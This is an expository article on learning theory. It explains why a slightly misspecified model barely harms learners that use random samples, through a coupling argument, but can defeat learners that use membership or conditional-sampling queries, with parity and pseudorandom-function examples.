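# Why a Slightly Wrong Model Is Harmless with Random Samples but Can Ruin a Learner That Chooses Its Queries

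## Random samples, chosen queries and slightly wrong models

Computational learning theory studies how much data and computation an algorithm needs to infer an unknown rule from examples. Its theorems usually assume that the rule belongs to a class the algorithm's designer fixed in advance, such as small decision trees or straight-line boundaries. Real rules rarely fit such a class exactly, so it matters how a provably correct algorithm behaves when the true rule lies just outside the class. That behavior depends on how the algorithm gets its data.

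### What counts as learning

The standard definition of success is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. An unknown function *f* gives every input a label, say 0 or 1. The learner sees inputs drawn independently at random from a distribution *D*, each with its label. It knows a class *F* that contains *f*, and after some number of examples it must output a guess *h*. The guess is good if *h* and *f* disagree on a fresh input from *D* with probability at most η, the target error. Since any random sample may be very unrepresentative, the learner has to produce a good guess only with probability at least 1 − δ.

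For a finite class the number of examples is modest, and the proof is short. A candidate with error above η agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − η, so it survives *m* of them with probability below $(1-\eta)^m \le e^{-\eta m}$. Adding this up over the whole class, the chance that any bad candidate survives is at most $|F|e^{-\eta m}$, which drops to δ once

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln|F| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

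A class of 2^100 functions, with η and δ both at 1%, needs about 7,400 examples, and any function in the class that fits them all will do. Finding such a function can take too long, so Valiant's definition also requires a running time polynomial in the size of the problem.

Sometimes there is no label to predict, and the learner has to reproduce a distribution, for instance a distribution over sentences. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*, use the usual criterion: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's estimate must lie close to the truth in *total variation distance*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and for distributions *P* and *Q* over a countable set it equals

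$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

Suppose one forecaster gives sun, cloud and rain the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The forecasts differ by 0.1 for sun, 0 for cloud and 0.1 for rain. The distance between them is 0.1, because no event has a larger difference.

### Being slightly wrong

A labelled function also defines a distribution over pairs of an input and its label, so total variation distance can be used for both kinds of learning. Let *f* be the truth and *g* a member of the class, and suppose they disagree on a set *B* of inputs that has probability ε under *D*. For each *x* in *B*, the pair (*x*, *f*(*x*)) has probability *D*(*x*) under the truth and zero under *g*, while (*x*, *g*(*x*)) has probability zero under the truth and *D*(*x*) under *g*. Each such *x* therefore adds $\frac{1}{2}(D(x)+D(x)) = D(x)$ to the distance.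 Inputs outside *B* add nothing, so the distance is exactly ε. If *D* is uniform over a million inputs and the two functions differ on ten of them, the distance is 0.00001.

*Misspecification* means that the truth lies outside the class. The *gap*, always written ε, is the total variation distance from the truth to the nearest member of the class. When *g* is that nearest member, *B* is the *bad set*.

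Theorems for the *realizable* setting assume that the gap is zero. Taken literally, they guarantee nothing even when ε is one in a billion. *Agnostic* learning drops this assumption and requires only that the output's error exceed that of the best member of the class by at most η, whatever the truth is. If the best member errs on 1% of inputs and η is 5%, the output may err on up to 6%. An agnostic guarantee would remove the worry about misspecification, but it can be far harder to get. For some classes that are easy to learn in the realizable setting, nobody knows an efficient agnostic learner.

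### From random samples to free questioning

Learners differ in how much control they have over their data. A learner that receives *independent samples* has none. Statisticians usually treat archives of past cases and collections of scraped text as independent samples, whether or not they are.

In *pool-based active learning*, the learner draws many unlabelled inputs at random and chooses which ones to have labelled. This suits annotation projects that have far more inputs than people can label. A hospital, for example, may hold a hundred thousand scans but have enough radiologist time to label only five hundred. With a *membership query*, the learner can construct the input instead of picking it from a pool. Many laboratory experiments work this way. For example, a chemist can make a compound that does not occur in nature and test whether it binds to a given protein.

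For a distribution over sequences, the corresponding device is a *conditional sampling oracle*. The learner supplies a prefix, and the oracle samples a continuation from the distribution conditioned on that prefix. (In another version, the learner names a set, and the oracle samples from the distribution restricted to it.) An empty prefix produces an ordinary sample. If each sequence is an input followed by its label, a prefix containing the whole input produces the label, so the oracle can also answer membership queries. The practical cases Kakade and colleagues have in mind are annotators who complete prompts generated by a language model and experts who demonstrate a task from a state the learner requests.

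Given any prefix, a *logit oracle* returns the log-probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), whereas the conditional sampling oracle returns samples. Some language model interfaces give users numbers of this kind. A learner can imitate conditional sampling by drawing a token with these probabilities, appending it to the prefix and querying again. It can also find the probabilities of rare continuations much faster than by sampling. A continuation with probability one in a million turns up about once in a million conditional samples, but a learner with a logit oracle can find its exact probability by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, using one query per token.

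Choosing queries can reduce the number of labels a learner needs, since one well-chosen label can be as informative as many random ones. More strikingly, some classes have a fast learning algorithm that uses queries but seem to have none that uses only random samples. Finite automata are an old example, which Dana Angluin's algorithm L* learns with the help of membership queries. The standard and simplest example is parity with noise.

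### Parity with noise

The learner has to find a secret subset of the positions 1 to *n*. Inputs are uniformly random strings of *n* bits, and the correct label of a string is 1 if it has an odd number of 1s in the secret positions and 0 otherwise. With *n* = 5 and secret positions 1, 3 and 4, the string 10110 has three 1s in those positions, so its correct label is 1. Each label then flips with probability α, a fixed number between 0 and one half.

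Without the flips, each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and slightly more than *n* of them are usually enough to find the secret by Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together until one unknown is left. Noise makes this fail because errors accumulate in the sums. A sum of *t* noisy equations holds with probability $\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}(1-2\alpha)^t$. At α = 0.1 and *t* = 50, this probability is only about seven millionths above one half.

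For *n* = 100 and α = 0.1, a thousand examples are almost certainly enough to identify the secret, because the right subset agrees with about 900 of the labels and a wrong one with about 500. The difficulty is finding the right subset, since the obvious method is to try all 2^100 subsets.

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a better algorithm in 2000. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) explains it step by step. The algorithm cuts the positions into about ½ log *n* blocks. It sorts the examples into buckets whose strings agree on the last block and adds one member of each bucket to the others, which turns that block into zeros. Then it does the same with the next block, until it can isolate single positions with sums of only about √*n* equations. These sums are short enough for a majority vote over many of them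 to outweigh the noise. Both the number of examples and the running time are $2^{O(n/\log n)}$. Vadim Lyubashevsky's 2005 version needs only slightly more than *n* examples but takes time $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$. In September 2026 Kothari and colleagues still described these two results as the best available.

The conjecture is that no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) gives a precise version: no randomized polynomial-time algorithm finds a uniformly random secret with constant probability once *n* is large. If the noise rate α is well below 1/*n*, a batch of *n* equations probably contains no error, and Gaussian elimination works again. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) identifies such easy regimes for a sparse variant, where each input has only a few 1s,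 but as late as October 2026 it left many cases open.

Parities also show why agnostic learning is not an easy solution. An agnostic learner has to handle random flips at rate α, among other situations, so an efficient agnostic learner for parities would refute the conjecture. The converse also holds for uniform inputs, because known algorithms reduce the problem with adversarial label noise to the problem with random noise, as *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) notes.

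Several hardness assumptions were refuted in the autumn of 2026, but this one appears to still stand. The most famous of those refuted was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula built from three-variable clauses, takes time $2^{cn}$ for some constant *c* > 0. OpenAI refuted it in October with an algorithm whose exponent is of order $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This does not contradict the noisy parity conjecture, which excludes only polynomial-time algorithms, and a subexponential algorithm for noisy parity had already been known for two decades. The new algorithm does not obviously help an attacker either. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for problems whose translation into 3-SAT adds too many variables, and the obvious translation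 of noisy parity, with at least *n* equations of about *n*/2 terms each, needs on the order of *n*² variables.

In November, Anthropic reported a quantum attack on some lattice problems, including versions of Learning With Errors, a relative of noisy parity that uses a modulus larger than 2. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, the attack exploits the algebraic structure of particular lattices. Anthropic reported no improvement against unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Plain noisy parity, with its uniformly random inputs, has no such structure.

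Still, the conjecture has less support than its fame suggests. Cryptographers base both secret-key and public-key encryption on it, yet Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call it a central open question whether its hardness can rest on worst-case assumptions, as that of Learning With Errors does. The limits of the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a family of algorithms, are also unreliable evidence here, though researchers often read them as a sign of true hardness. Kothari and colleagues prove that the hierarchy would need exponential time on a close variant of the problem that their own algorithm solves faster. The remaining evidence is mainly that people have tried to find a fast algorithm and failed, and human failure counts for less than it did a year ago. If noisy parity turned out to be easy, learners would have one less reason to ask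 queries, but a small gap would have the same effect on those that ask them.

Noisy parity is easy with queries. In the method Kakade and colleagues describe, the learner asks for the label of the string whose only 1 is in position *i*. The correct label is 1 exactly when *i* belongs to the secret. Noise may flip the answer, but if the noise is fresh each time, the learner can repeat the query and take the majority answer. At α = 0.1, 31 repetitions bring the chance of a wrong majority below one in 20,000, so for *n* = 100 the learner recovers the whole secret with 3,100 queries and fails less than 0.5% of the time. A random string of 100 bits has exactly one 1 with probability about 8 × 10⁻²⁹, so a learner that relies on random samples will almost certainly never see one.

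Suppose the gap between the truth and the model class is one in a million, and two learners have been proved correct for every member of the class. The learner that reads a few thousand independent samples keeps its guarantee almost intact, because random data would hardly ever reveal the error. The learner that chooses its own queries can lose its guarantee completely, even though it has more power to investigate.

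## Why a small gap is harmless with independent samples

Let *Q* be the true distribution and *Q*′ a member of the class at distance ε from it. Suppose a theorem guarantees that, given *n* independent samples from any member of the class, the learner outputs something within η of that member, except with probability at most δ. The samples actually come from *Q*, which the theorem does not cover. The output is still within η + ε of *Q*, except with probability at most δ + *n*ε. The proof is short and applies to every learner with such a guarantee.

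### The coupling proof

A *coupling* of *Q* and *Q*′ is a way of drawing a pair (*X*, *X*′) so that *X* has distribution *Q* and *X*′ has distribution *Q*′. The two may depend on each other in any way. The proof needs a coupling that makes *X* and *X*′ equal as often as possible.

In the weather example, one forecast gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. We can draw one outcome from each forecast so that the two draws agree 90% of the time. Both draws are sun with probability 0.4, cloud with probability 0.3 and rain with probability 0.2. These are the smaller of the two forecasts' probabilities for each outcome, and they add up to 0.9. In the remaining 10% of cases, the first draw is sun and the second is rain. The first draw is then sun with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the second is rain with probability 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, as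 the forecasts require.

The same construction works for any *Q* and *Q*′. Since the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, the overlap is

$$\sum_x \min\big(Q(x),Q'(x)\big) = 1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_x|Q(x)-Q'(x)| = 1-\varepsilon,$$

so the draws agree with probability 1 − ε. No coupling does better. For any event *A*, the difference *Q*(*A*) − *Q*′(*A*) is at most the probability that *X* lands in *A* and *X*′ does not, which can only happen when the draws differ. Bousquet, Kane and Moran (2019), in *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation*, accordingly give the smallest achievable probability of a difference as another formula for total variation distance. For labelled functions the coupling is simpler still: draw one input *x* from *D* and label it with both *f* and *g*. The two examples differ exactly when *x* falls in the bad set.

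Now repeat the coupling *n* times independently. Each pair differs with probability ε, so the probability that at least one of them differs is at most *n*ε. (If the draws have different distributions, the sum of their separate gaps replaces *n*ε, as *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018) shows in the course of a proof about disordered magnets.)

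Finally, imagine running the learner on both samples, with the same coin tosses if it uses any. The second sample comes from a member of the class, so the theorem applies and the learner fails on it with probability at most δ. The two samples are identical except with probability *n*ε, and identical samples give identical outputs. So, except with probability δ + *n*ε, the output on the real data is within η of *Q*′. Since *Q*′ is within ε of *Q*, the triangle inequality gives

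$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{TV}(\text{output},Q) > \eta+\varepsilon\big] \le \delta+n\varepsilon.$$

If *n* is 10,000 and ε is one in a million, *n*ε is 0.01. A learner that fails at most 1% of the time without the gap fails at most 2% of the time with it, and its error grows by at most one millionth.

The proof doesn't depend on how the learner works, so nobody has to modify the learner or read its code. Nobody has to find *Q*′ either. The probability of any event that depends only on the sample and the coin tosses changes by at most *n*ε, so the bound also covers properties such as the learner's running time and memory use. This is a case of the data processing inequality, by which putting two distributions through the same procedure never increases the total variation distance between them (Kontorovich, 2024, *On the tensorization of the variational distance*).

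Hypothesis testing gives another way to see this. Suppose a fair coin decides whether *n* samples come from *Q* or from *Q*′, and a statistician who knows both distributions exactly must guess which. The best possible success rate is ½(1 + *t*), where *t* is the total variation distance between the joint distributions of the *n* samples under *Q* and *Q*′, as Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) note in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*. Here *t* is at most *n*ε, so the statistician is right at most 50.5% of the time. No learner can fail much more often on *Q* than on *Q*′, because the statistician could then beat this limit by guessing *Q* whenever the learner failed.

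### The limit at 1/n

The argument works only if ε is well below 1/*n*. At ε = 1/*n* the bound on the probability of failure is δ + 1, which is uninformative because a probability is never above 1.

This condition becomes stricter as the target error shrinks, because *n* grows. The learner for a class of 2^100 functions needed about 7,400 examples to reach an error of 1%, so the argument requires a gap well below 0.00014. The gap between the truth and the class must therefore be far smaller than the target error. Extra data does no harm, since the learner can discard any examples beyond the *n* that the theorem requires.

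Could a cleverer proof do better? Sometimes, but not in general. Kontorovich compares two pairs of coins, both with a gap of 1/*n*. In the first pair, one coin never lands heads and the other does so with probability 1/*n*. After *n* tosses the total variation distance between the two records is above 0.63, because the second coin has probably landed heads at least once. In the other pair, the coins land heads with probabilities just above and just below one half. Their records are then at most 1/√*n* apart, which is 0.01 for 10,000 tosses. Avital and colleagues give a formula that covers both cases. For two coins with a gap of ε whose heads probabilities average *m*, the distance after *n* tosses is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of the three numbers

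$$1,\qquad n\varepsilon,\qquad \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}{2\sqrt{m(1-m)}}.$$

When *m* is near one half, the denominator is about 1, and the gap is detectable only once it reaches about 1/√*n*. When one of the probabilities is zero and the other is small, the middle term determines the detection threshold, which is 1/*n*.

So a truth that slightly changes the probabilities of common outcomes is less dangerous than one that adds a rare new outcome. Labelled functions always fall in the second category, because an example from the bad set, labelled by *f*, is impossible under *g*. Examples from outside the bad set are equally likely under *f* and *g*, so the distance between the two samples is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^*n*. The coupling bound is therefore close to the actual distance whenever *n*ε is small, though it doesn't describe how a particular learner responds to a few unexpected labels.

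### One wrong label

Gaussian elimination for noiseless parity shows how severe the problem can be. Each random example is a linear equation modulo 2, and 60 of them determine a secret subset of 50 positions with probability above 99.9%.

Suppose that the truth agrees with a parity except on a bad set of probability 0.05. All 60 labels match the parity with probability 0.95^60, or about 5%. In the other 95% of cases, the 60 equations in 50 unknowns nearly always contradict each other, and elimination ends at 0 = 1 without showing which label is wrong. A learner that stops after 50 independent equations finds no contradiction and outputs a subset, but a single wrong label among those 50 makes the subset wrong. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all strings, so the output is then about as accurate as a coin toss. With a gap of one in a million, all 60 labels match the parity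 with probability 99.994%.

The learner can partly remedy this by drawing fresh batches of 60 examples until one is consistent. This takes about 22 batches on average, and a bad batch passes the test only about one time in a thousand. But with 500 positions and 510 examples per batch, the chance of a clean batch is about 4 in a trillion. Retrying raises the limit by a modest factor, and beyond that the learner fails as completely as before.

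Elimination is fragile because it relies on every label. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, describes Michael Kearns's finding that many PAC algorithms have versions that use only averages over the data, such as the fraction of positive examples with a given feature. Kearns studied random label noise, but these versions also work well under misspecification, because replacing *Q*′ with *Q* shifts the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 by at most ε. If a learner needs its averages only to within 0.01, a gap of 0.001 uses up only a tenth of that tolerance, however many examples it reads.

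Kearns proved that parity has no efficient algorithm of this type. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* points out that a learner can still handle misspecified parities with uniform inputs in subexponential time by combining the reduction to random noise with the algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman.

### Learning with a larger gap

Above the limit, a learner needs a guarantee designed for misspecification. With labels, the standard method is *empirical risk minimization*, which returns the member of the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. For a finite class *F*, if

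$$n \ge \frac{2}{\eta^2}\ln\frac{2|F|}{\delta},$$

the error of that member is at most ε + η, except with probability δ. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expectation, puts a given member's observed error within η/2 of its true error except with probability $2e^{-n\eta^2/2}$. The condition on *n* makes this hold for the whole class at once. The chosen member looks at least as good as the best one, and the two estimates together can mislead by at most η.

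Allowing for a gap raises the number of examples needed for the class of 2^100 functions, with η and δ at 1%, from 7,400 to about 1.5 million. For infinite classes, the *VC dimension* *d* replaces the logarithm of the class's size. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and it is 3 for straight-line boundaries in the plane. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) gives the optimal number of examples as order (*d* + log(1/δ))/η² in the agnostic setting and (*d* + log(1/δ))/η in the realizable one.

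A gap that is small without being tiny falls between these two rates. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, construct a learner whose error, for every δ up to one half, is with probability at least 1 − δ no more than

$$\varepsilon+7\cdot10^8\left(\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

The constant makes the formula useless for planning an experiment, but the formula still shows how the error scales, and it matches a known lower bound up to constants. While ε is below about *d*/*n*, the square root is no larger than the last term, and the learner does about as well as if the gap were zero. The coupling argument only covers gaps up to about 1/*n*, so for a class with *d* = 1,000 this learner tolerates a gap about a thousand times as large. When ε exceeds *d*/*n*, the learner's error rises gradually.

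Computation is the harder problem, since empirical risk minimization can mean searching the whole class, as in the obvious method for noisy parity.

When the learner has to reproduce a distribution, it has no mistakes to count. It could try to estimate the total variation distance from the truth to each candidate, but Bousquet and colleagues point out that this requires a number of samples proportional to the number of possible outcomes. *Minimum-distance estimation*, which Yannis Yatracos introduced in 1985, avoids this by using only a few events. For each pair of candidates, the learner takes the set of outcomes to which one gives more probability than the other. It then chooses the candidate whose probabilities for these sets are closest to the sample frequencies, judging each candidate by the set where the difference is largest.

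Let *s* be the largest sampling error on any of the sets. The candidate nearest the truth, *Q*′, differs from the observed frequencies by at most ε + *s* on every set, and so does the chosen candidate, because it fits them at least as well. The two candidates therefore differ from each other by at most 2ε + 2*s* on every set. One of these sets is the one on which they differ most, and their difference there equals their total variation distance, so that distance is also at most 2ε + 2*s*. Since *Q*′ is within ε of the truth, the chosen candidate is within 3ε + 2*s* of the truth.

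With *k* candidates there are fewer than *k*² sets, so (2/η²) ln(2*k*²/δ) samples are enough to keep 2*s* below η with probability 1 − δ. For a thousand candidates, with η and δ both at 1%, this is about 380,000 samples. If the gap is 0.05, the error is then at most 0.16, even though *n*ε is about 19,000.

Compton and Li (2026), in *Density estimation for Hellinger via minimum-distance estimators*, state the version for infinite classes, in which the expected error is at most 3ε plus a term of order √(*v*/*n*), where *v* is the VC dimension of the collection of sets. They also report that, for mixtures of *k* bell curves on a line, an earlier estimator of this kind reaches an error of order √(*k*/*n*) in nearly linear time. Bousquet and colleagues prove that 3 is the best possible factor on ε for a learner that must return one of the candidates. If the learner may return any distribution,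 the best possible factor is 2.

### What the coupling proof assumes

Every observation comes from *Q*. If a tenth of the data came from another source where inputs from the bad set were common, the gap between *Q* and *Q*′ would not limit the number of misleading examples.

The guarantee also measures success under the same *Q*. Suppose the bad set consists of scans from an unusual machine that produces one scan in a million. Every prediction could be wrong at a hospital that owns only that machine, and the theorem would still be true. Compton and Li observe that even a mixture estimator with the optimal total variation error can ignore any component whose weight is below about 1/√*n*. In a million samples, nearly a thousand could come from such a component.

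Finally, the learner cannot choose its inputs. Each new input falls in the bad set with probability ε, whatever the learner has seen or computed so far, and summing this probability over *n* inputs gives the bound *n*ε. The argument fails once the learner can query any input it likes, as Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) note in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*.

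## Which step fails when the learner chooses its queries

The coupling proof compares a sample from the truth with a sample from the nearest member of the class. A learner that chooses its queries has no sample fixed in advance, because each query can depend on earlier answers. Most of the proof still works for such a learner, but the step that bounds the chance of meeting the bad set fails.

### Coupling two runs

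Let *f* be the true function, *g* the nearest member of the class and *B* the bad set. Suppose we run the learner twice with the same coin tosses, answering its queries with *f* in one run and *g* in the other. The first query is the same in both runs. If it lies outside *B*, the two answers agree, so the second query is also the same, and so on until a query lands in *B*. Up to that point, the two *transcripts*, the full records of the learner's queries and the answers it received, are identical.

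Let *x*₁, …, *x*_*q* be the queries in the run that *g* answers. The transcripts can differ only if one of these inputs lies in *B*, so

$$\Pr[\text{transcripts differ}] \le \sum_{i=1}^{q}\Pr[x_i\in B].$$

The learner's theorem covers this run, because *g* belongs to the class. Identical transcripts and coin tosses give identical outputs, and *g* is within ε of *f*, so

$$\Pr[\text{error on } f > \eta+\varepsilon] \le \delta+\sum_{i=1}^{q}\Pr[x_i\in B].$$

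Every probability on the right-hand side is for the run with *g*, so we don't need to work out how the learner reacts to an answer that no member of the class would give.

Cryptographers use the same argument to limit how much an attacker's chances can change when they replace part of a system with an idealized version. If two experiments behave identically unless some event happens, the attacker's chances differ by at most the probability of that event. David Pointcheval calls this Shoup's Lemma in lecture slides on such proofs. *Sequences of Games* (Victor Shoup, 2006) is a tutorial on building whole security proofs from such comparisons.

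Each random example from the data distribution *D* contributes ε to the sum, so *n* examples contribute *n*ε. The learner determines the distribution of a chosen query, but the gap limits the probability of *B* only under *D*. If the learner always starts with the same input and that input lies in *B*, the first term of the sum is 1, and the bound is useless even if ε is 10⁻³⁰.

A worthless bound doesn't prove that the learner fails, since the learner might get a strange answer and still output something good. But the parity learner shows that a learner can also go completely wrong.

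### Fifty wrong labels

Without noise, the query learner can identify any parity exactly by querying each string with a single 1 once. With 50 positions, this takes 50 queries.

Suppose an adversary chooses the true function *f*. It takes a parity *g* with secret set *S* and picks any other set *T*. On the 50 strings with a single 1, *f* matches the parity with secret set *T*, and on every other string it matches *g*. The learner queries those 50 strings, gets answers that all fit *T*, and outputs *T*. Like any wrong parity, *T* predicts the labels no better than random guessing.

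The bad set contains at most 50 of the roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁵ strings, so the gap is at most 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the adversary changes just one label, that of the string whose only 1 is in position 7, the learner gets position 7 wrong and every other position right, but its output is still wrong on half of all strings. The gap is then about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Random examples almost never reveal such changes. At a million random strings per second, it would take about 260 days on average to draw one of the 50. The probability that 60 random examples include one is below 3 × 10⁻¹², and if they don't, Gaussian elimination on them works as usual.

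Repeating a query doesn't help either. The learner for noisy parities could take a majority vote because the noise was fresh each time, but *f* is a fixed function and gives the same wrong label every time. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, call such errors persistent and note that they are generally harder to handle than errors that vary from one query to the next.

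The learner could detect the failure by testing its answer on ten fresh random examples, where a wrong parity makes at least one mistake with probability 99.9%. It could then switch to Gaussian elimination. A small change to its queries would also fix the failure. So the attack can make this particular algorithm fail, but the class remains easy to learn.

### When no efficient learner succeeds

Some classes offer no alternative to switch to. The following example uses a *pseudorandom function family*, which contains one function π_*k* for each secret key *k*. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Someone who can only query the function, without the key, cannot distinguish it in polynomial time from a function whose labels are independent coin tosses, except with negligible probability.

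Let the inputs be uniformly distributed *n*-bit strings, let the keys also be *n*-bit strings, and fix *n* of the inputs in advance. The class contains one function *f*_*k* for each key *k*. On the *i*-th fixed input, *f*_*k* returns the *i*-th bit of *k*, and on every other input it returns π_*k*. A learner with membership queries reads the key by querying the *n* fixed inputs and outputs *f*_*k* exactly.

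Now suppose the true function returns 0 on all *n* fixed inputs, which erases the key, and agrees with *f*_*k* everywhere else. For *n* = 128, the two functions differ on at most 128 of the 2¹²⁸ inputs, a fraction of about 4 × 10⁻³⁷. A learner that still queries the fixed inputs to get the key will get all zeros and output a function unrelated to the true one.

No efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing, however it chooses its queries. If one could, we could run it on a black box containing either π_*k* for a random key or a truly random function, answering 0 on the fixed inputs and passing on the box's answer everywhere else. We would then test the learner's output on fresh random inputs. If the box contains π_*k*, the learner is querying exactly the function with the erased key, so its output predicts the labels noticeably better than chance. If the box contains a truly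 random function, the labels of inputs that never came up are random bits independent of everything the learner saw, so no output can predict them better than chance. The test would therefore distinguish π_*k* from a truly random function, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out.

The argument assumes that pseudorandom functions exist. Cryptographers can build them from any one-way function, which is a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. Some assumption is unavoidable, because if P were equal to NP, a learner could draw random examples and quickly find a key that fits them all.

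*On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* (Feldman, 2009) contains a published version of the example. It was already well known that hiding an encoding of each function in a fixed part of the domain makes a hard class easy to learn with queries. Feldman notes that this trick fails in the agnostic setting, because the truth can be random on that part and agree with a member of the class everywhere else.

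Erasing the key removes only the advantage that queries gave, because this class could not be learned efficiently from random examples even with a gap of zero. Only classes for which efficient learners need queries can become hard in this way. If a class has an efficient learner that uses only random examples, anyone worried about misspecification can use that learner, and by the coupling argument it tolerates any gap well below 1/*n*, where *n* is now the number of examples.

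### Replacing queries with computation

A learner with unlimited time can recover the erased key. Once the original query learner's coin tosses are fixed, each of its queries depends only on the answers so far, and its output depends only on the complete list of answers. With *q* yes-or-no queries there are at most 2^*q* such lists, and so at most 2^*q* outputs. One of these lists contains the answers *g* would give, and the original learner's theorem guarantees that the corresponding output is good for *g*, except with probability δ over the coin tosses. That output is then also good for *f*, up to ε. So the unlimited-time learner can run the original learner on every possible list of answers without asking any real queries, collect the outputs, and use random examples to pick a good one.

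In both examples above, the right list of answers leads to exactly *g*. Unless a random example lands in the bad set, *g* fits all *m* examples. The calculation for finite classes then applies, with 2^*q* in place of the size of the class, so that

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\eta}\left(q\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples are enough to rule out all the bad candidates, except with probability δ. For a 128-bit key, with η and δ at 1%, this is about 9,300 examples. They contain enough information to find the key, but a computer that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

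The method also works with imperfect candidates if the learner chooses the one with the fewest mistakes instead of requiring a perfect fit. If the best candidate has an error rate of at most η/4, about eight times as many examples suffice, by standard bounds on the number of mistakes in a random sample. The gap can therefore be a constant fraction of the target error, whereas the coupling argument for samples requires it to be well below one over the number of examples.

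*Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2021) contains the closest published form of this argument. Its algorithm starts with a realizable learner that needs *n* random examples. It draws *n* unlabelled inputs, runs the learner on every labelling of those inputs that the class allows, and returns the output with the fewest mistakes on a fresh labelled sample. This gives a fully agnostic learner, using a labelled sample of order (*n* + log(1/δ))/η². The query version differs because the learner's queries change with the simulated answers. *The Role of Randomness in Stability* (2025) builds on the same method to make agnostic learners that often return the same output on different samples.

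Hopkins and colleagues explain why their algorithm has to be slow. Some classes, such as straight-line boundaries in many dimensions, are easy to learn in the realizable setting, but finding a nearly best member is NP-hard in the agnostic one. Because the algorithm returns a member of the class, a version that was efficient in general would imply P = NP.

Besides more computation, a learner that needed *q* well-chosen labels now needs about *q*/η random ones, which defeats the purpose when labels are hard to get. Robust learners that keep choosing their queries can also need many more of them. *Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting* (2021) constructs a class on *n* inputs that a learner relying on realizability can handle with a constant number of queries. Any learner with even a weak form of agnostic guarantee needs on the order of *n*/log(*n*/δ) queries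 when the truth is some member of that class, even though the class is then correctly specified.

### Queries in agnostic learning

In 1994 Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie conjectured that membership queries could not help agnostic learners. Feldman proved this for learners that must work under every data distribution. If such a learner succeeds with queries, another with nearly the same running time succeeds without them.

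The proof constructs a small artificial learning problem in which someone who has only random examples can answer every query. It starts with *m* random labelled examples. If the labels are noisy, the same input may appear with both labels, so the proof removes these contradictory examples in pairs. Every function is right on exactly one example of each pair, so removing the pairs does not change which function fits best. For example, if 1,000 examples contain 100 contradictory pairs, every function makes exactly 100 mistakes on those 200 examples.

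We next define an artificial truth that gives the remaining inputs their labels from the sample and gives all other inputs the label 1. The artificial data distribution is uniform over the remaining examples. We then run the query learner. When it requests a random example, we draw one from the remaining examples. When it makes a membership query, we look up the input among those examples and answer with its label, or with 1 if it isn't there.

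The learner's guarantee holds for every data distribution and every truth, so it holds in this world too. With a target of η/2, the learner's output has an error rate on the remaining examples at most η/2 above that of the best member of the class. Putting the contradictory pairs back adds the same number of mistakes to every function and enlarges the sample, so the difference in error rates is still at most η/2.

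Finally, let *d* be the VC dimension of the class together with the learner's possible outputs. With a sample of order (*d* log(*d*/η) + log(1/δ))/η², every function in this collection has an error on the sample within η/4 of its error on the original distribution. Applying this bound to both the output and the best member of the class shows that the output's excess error on the original distribution is at most η/2 + η/4 + η/4 = η.

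The learner succeeded even though every query about an unseen input received the answer 1, so it could not have relied on those answers. In *Agnostic Membership Query Learning with Nontrivial Savings*, Karchmer (2023) gives agnostic query learners for certain small circuits under distributions that consist of a few independent blocks. Karchmer notes that, by this argument, extending these learners to arbitrary distributions would make their queries unnecessary.

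This theorem doesn't directly settle what happens when the gap is tiny, because an agnostic learner must compete with the best member of the class even when that member errs on 40% of inputs. A learner can fail at this and still handle a gap of one in a million, as Gaussian elimination does for parities.

The construction in the proof still applies when the gap is tiny. Suppose a member *g* of the class labels the original examples without noise. The artificial truth then agrees with *g* on every input in the sample, and the artificial data distribution produces only those inputs, so the gap is zero. The artificial truth may disagree with *g* on almost every input outside the sample. A query learner that kept its guarantee under every data distribution whenever the gap was zero would succeed here, and the same proof would turn it into a learner that uses only random examples.

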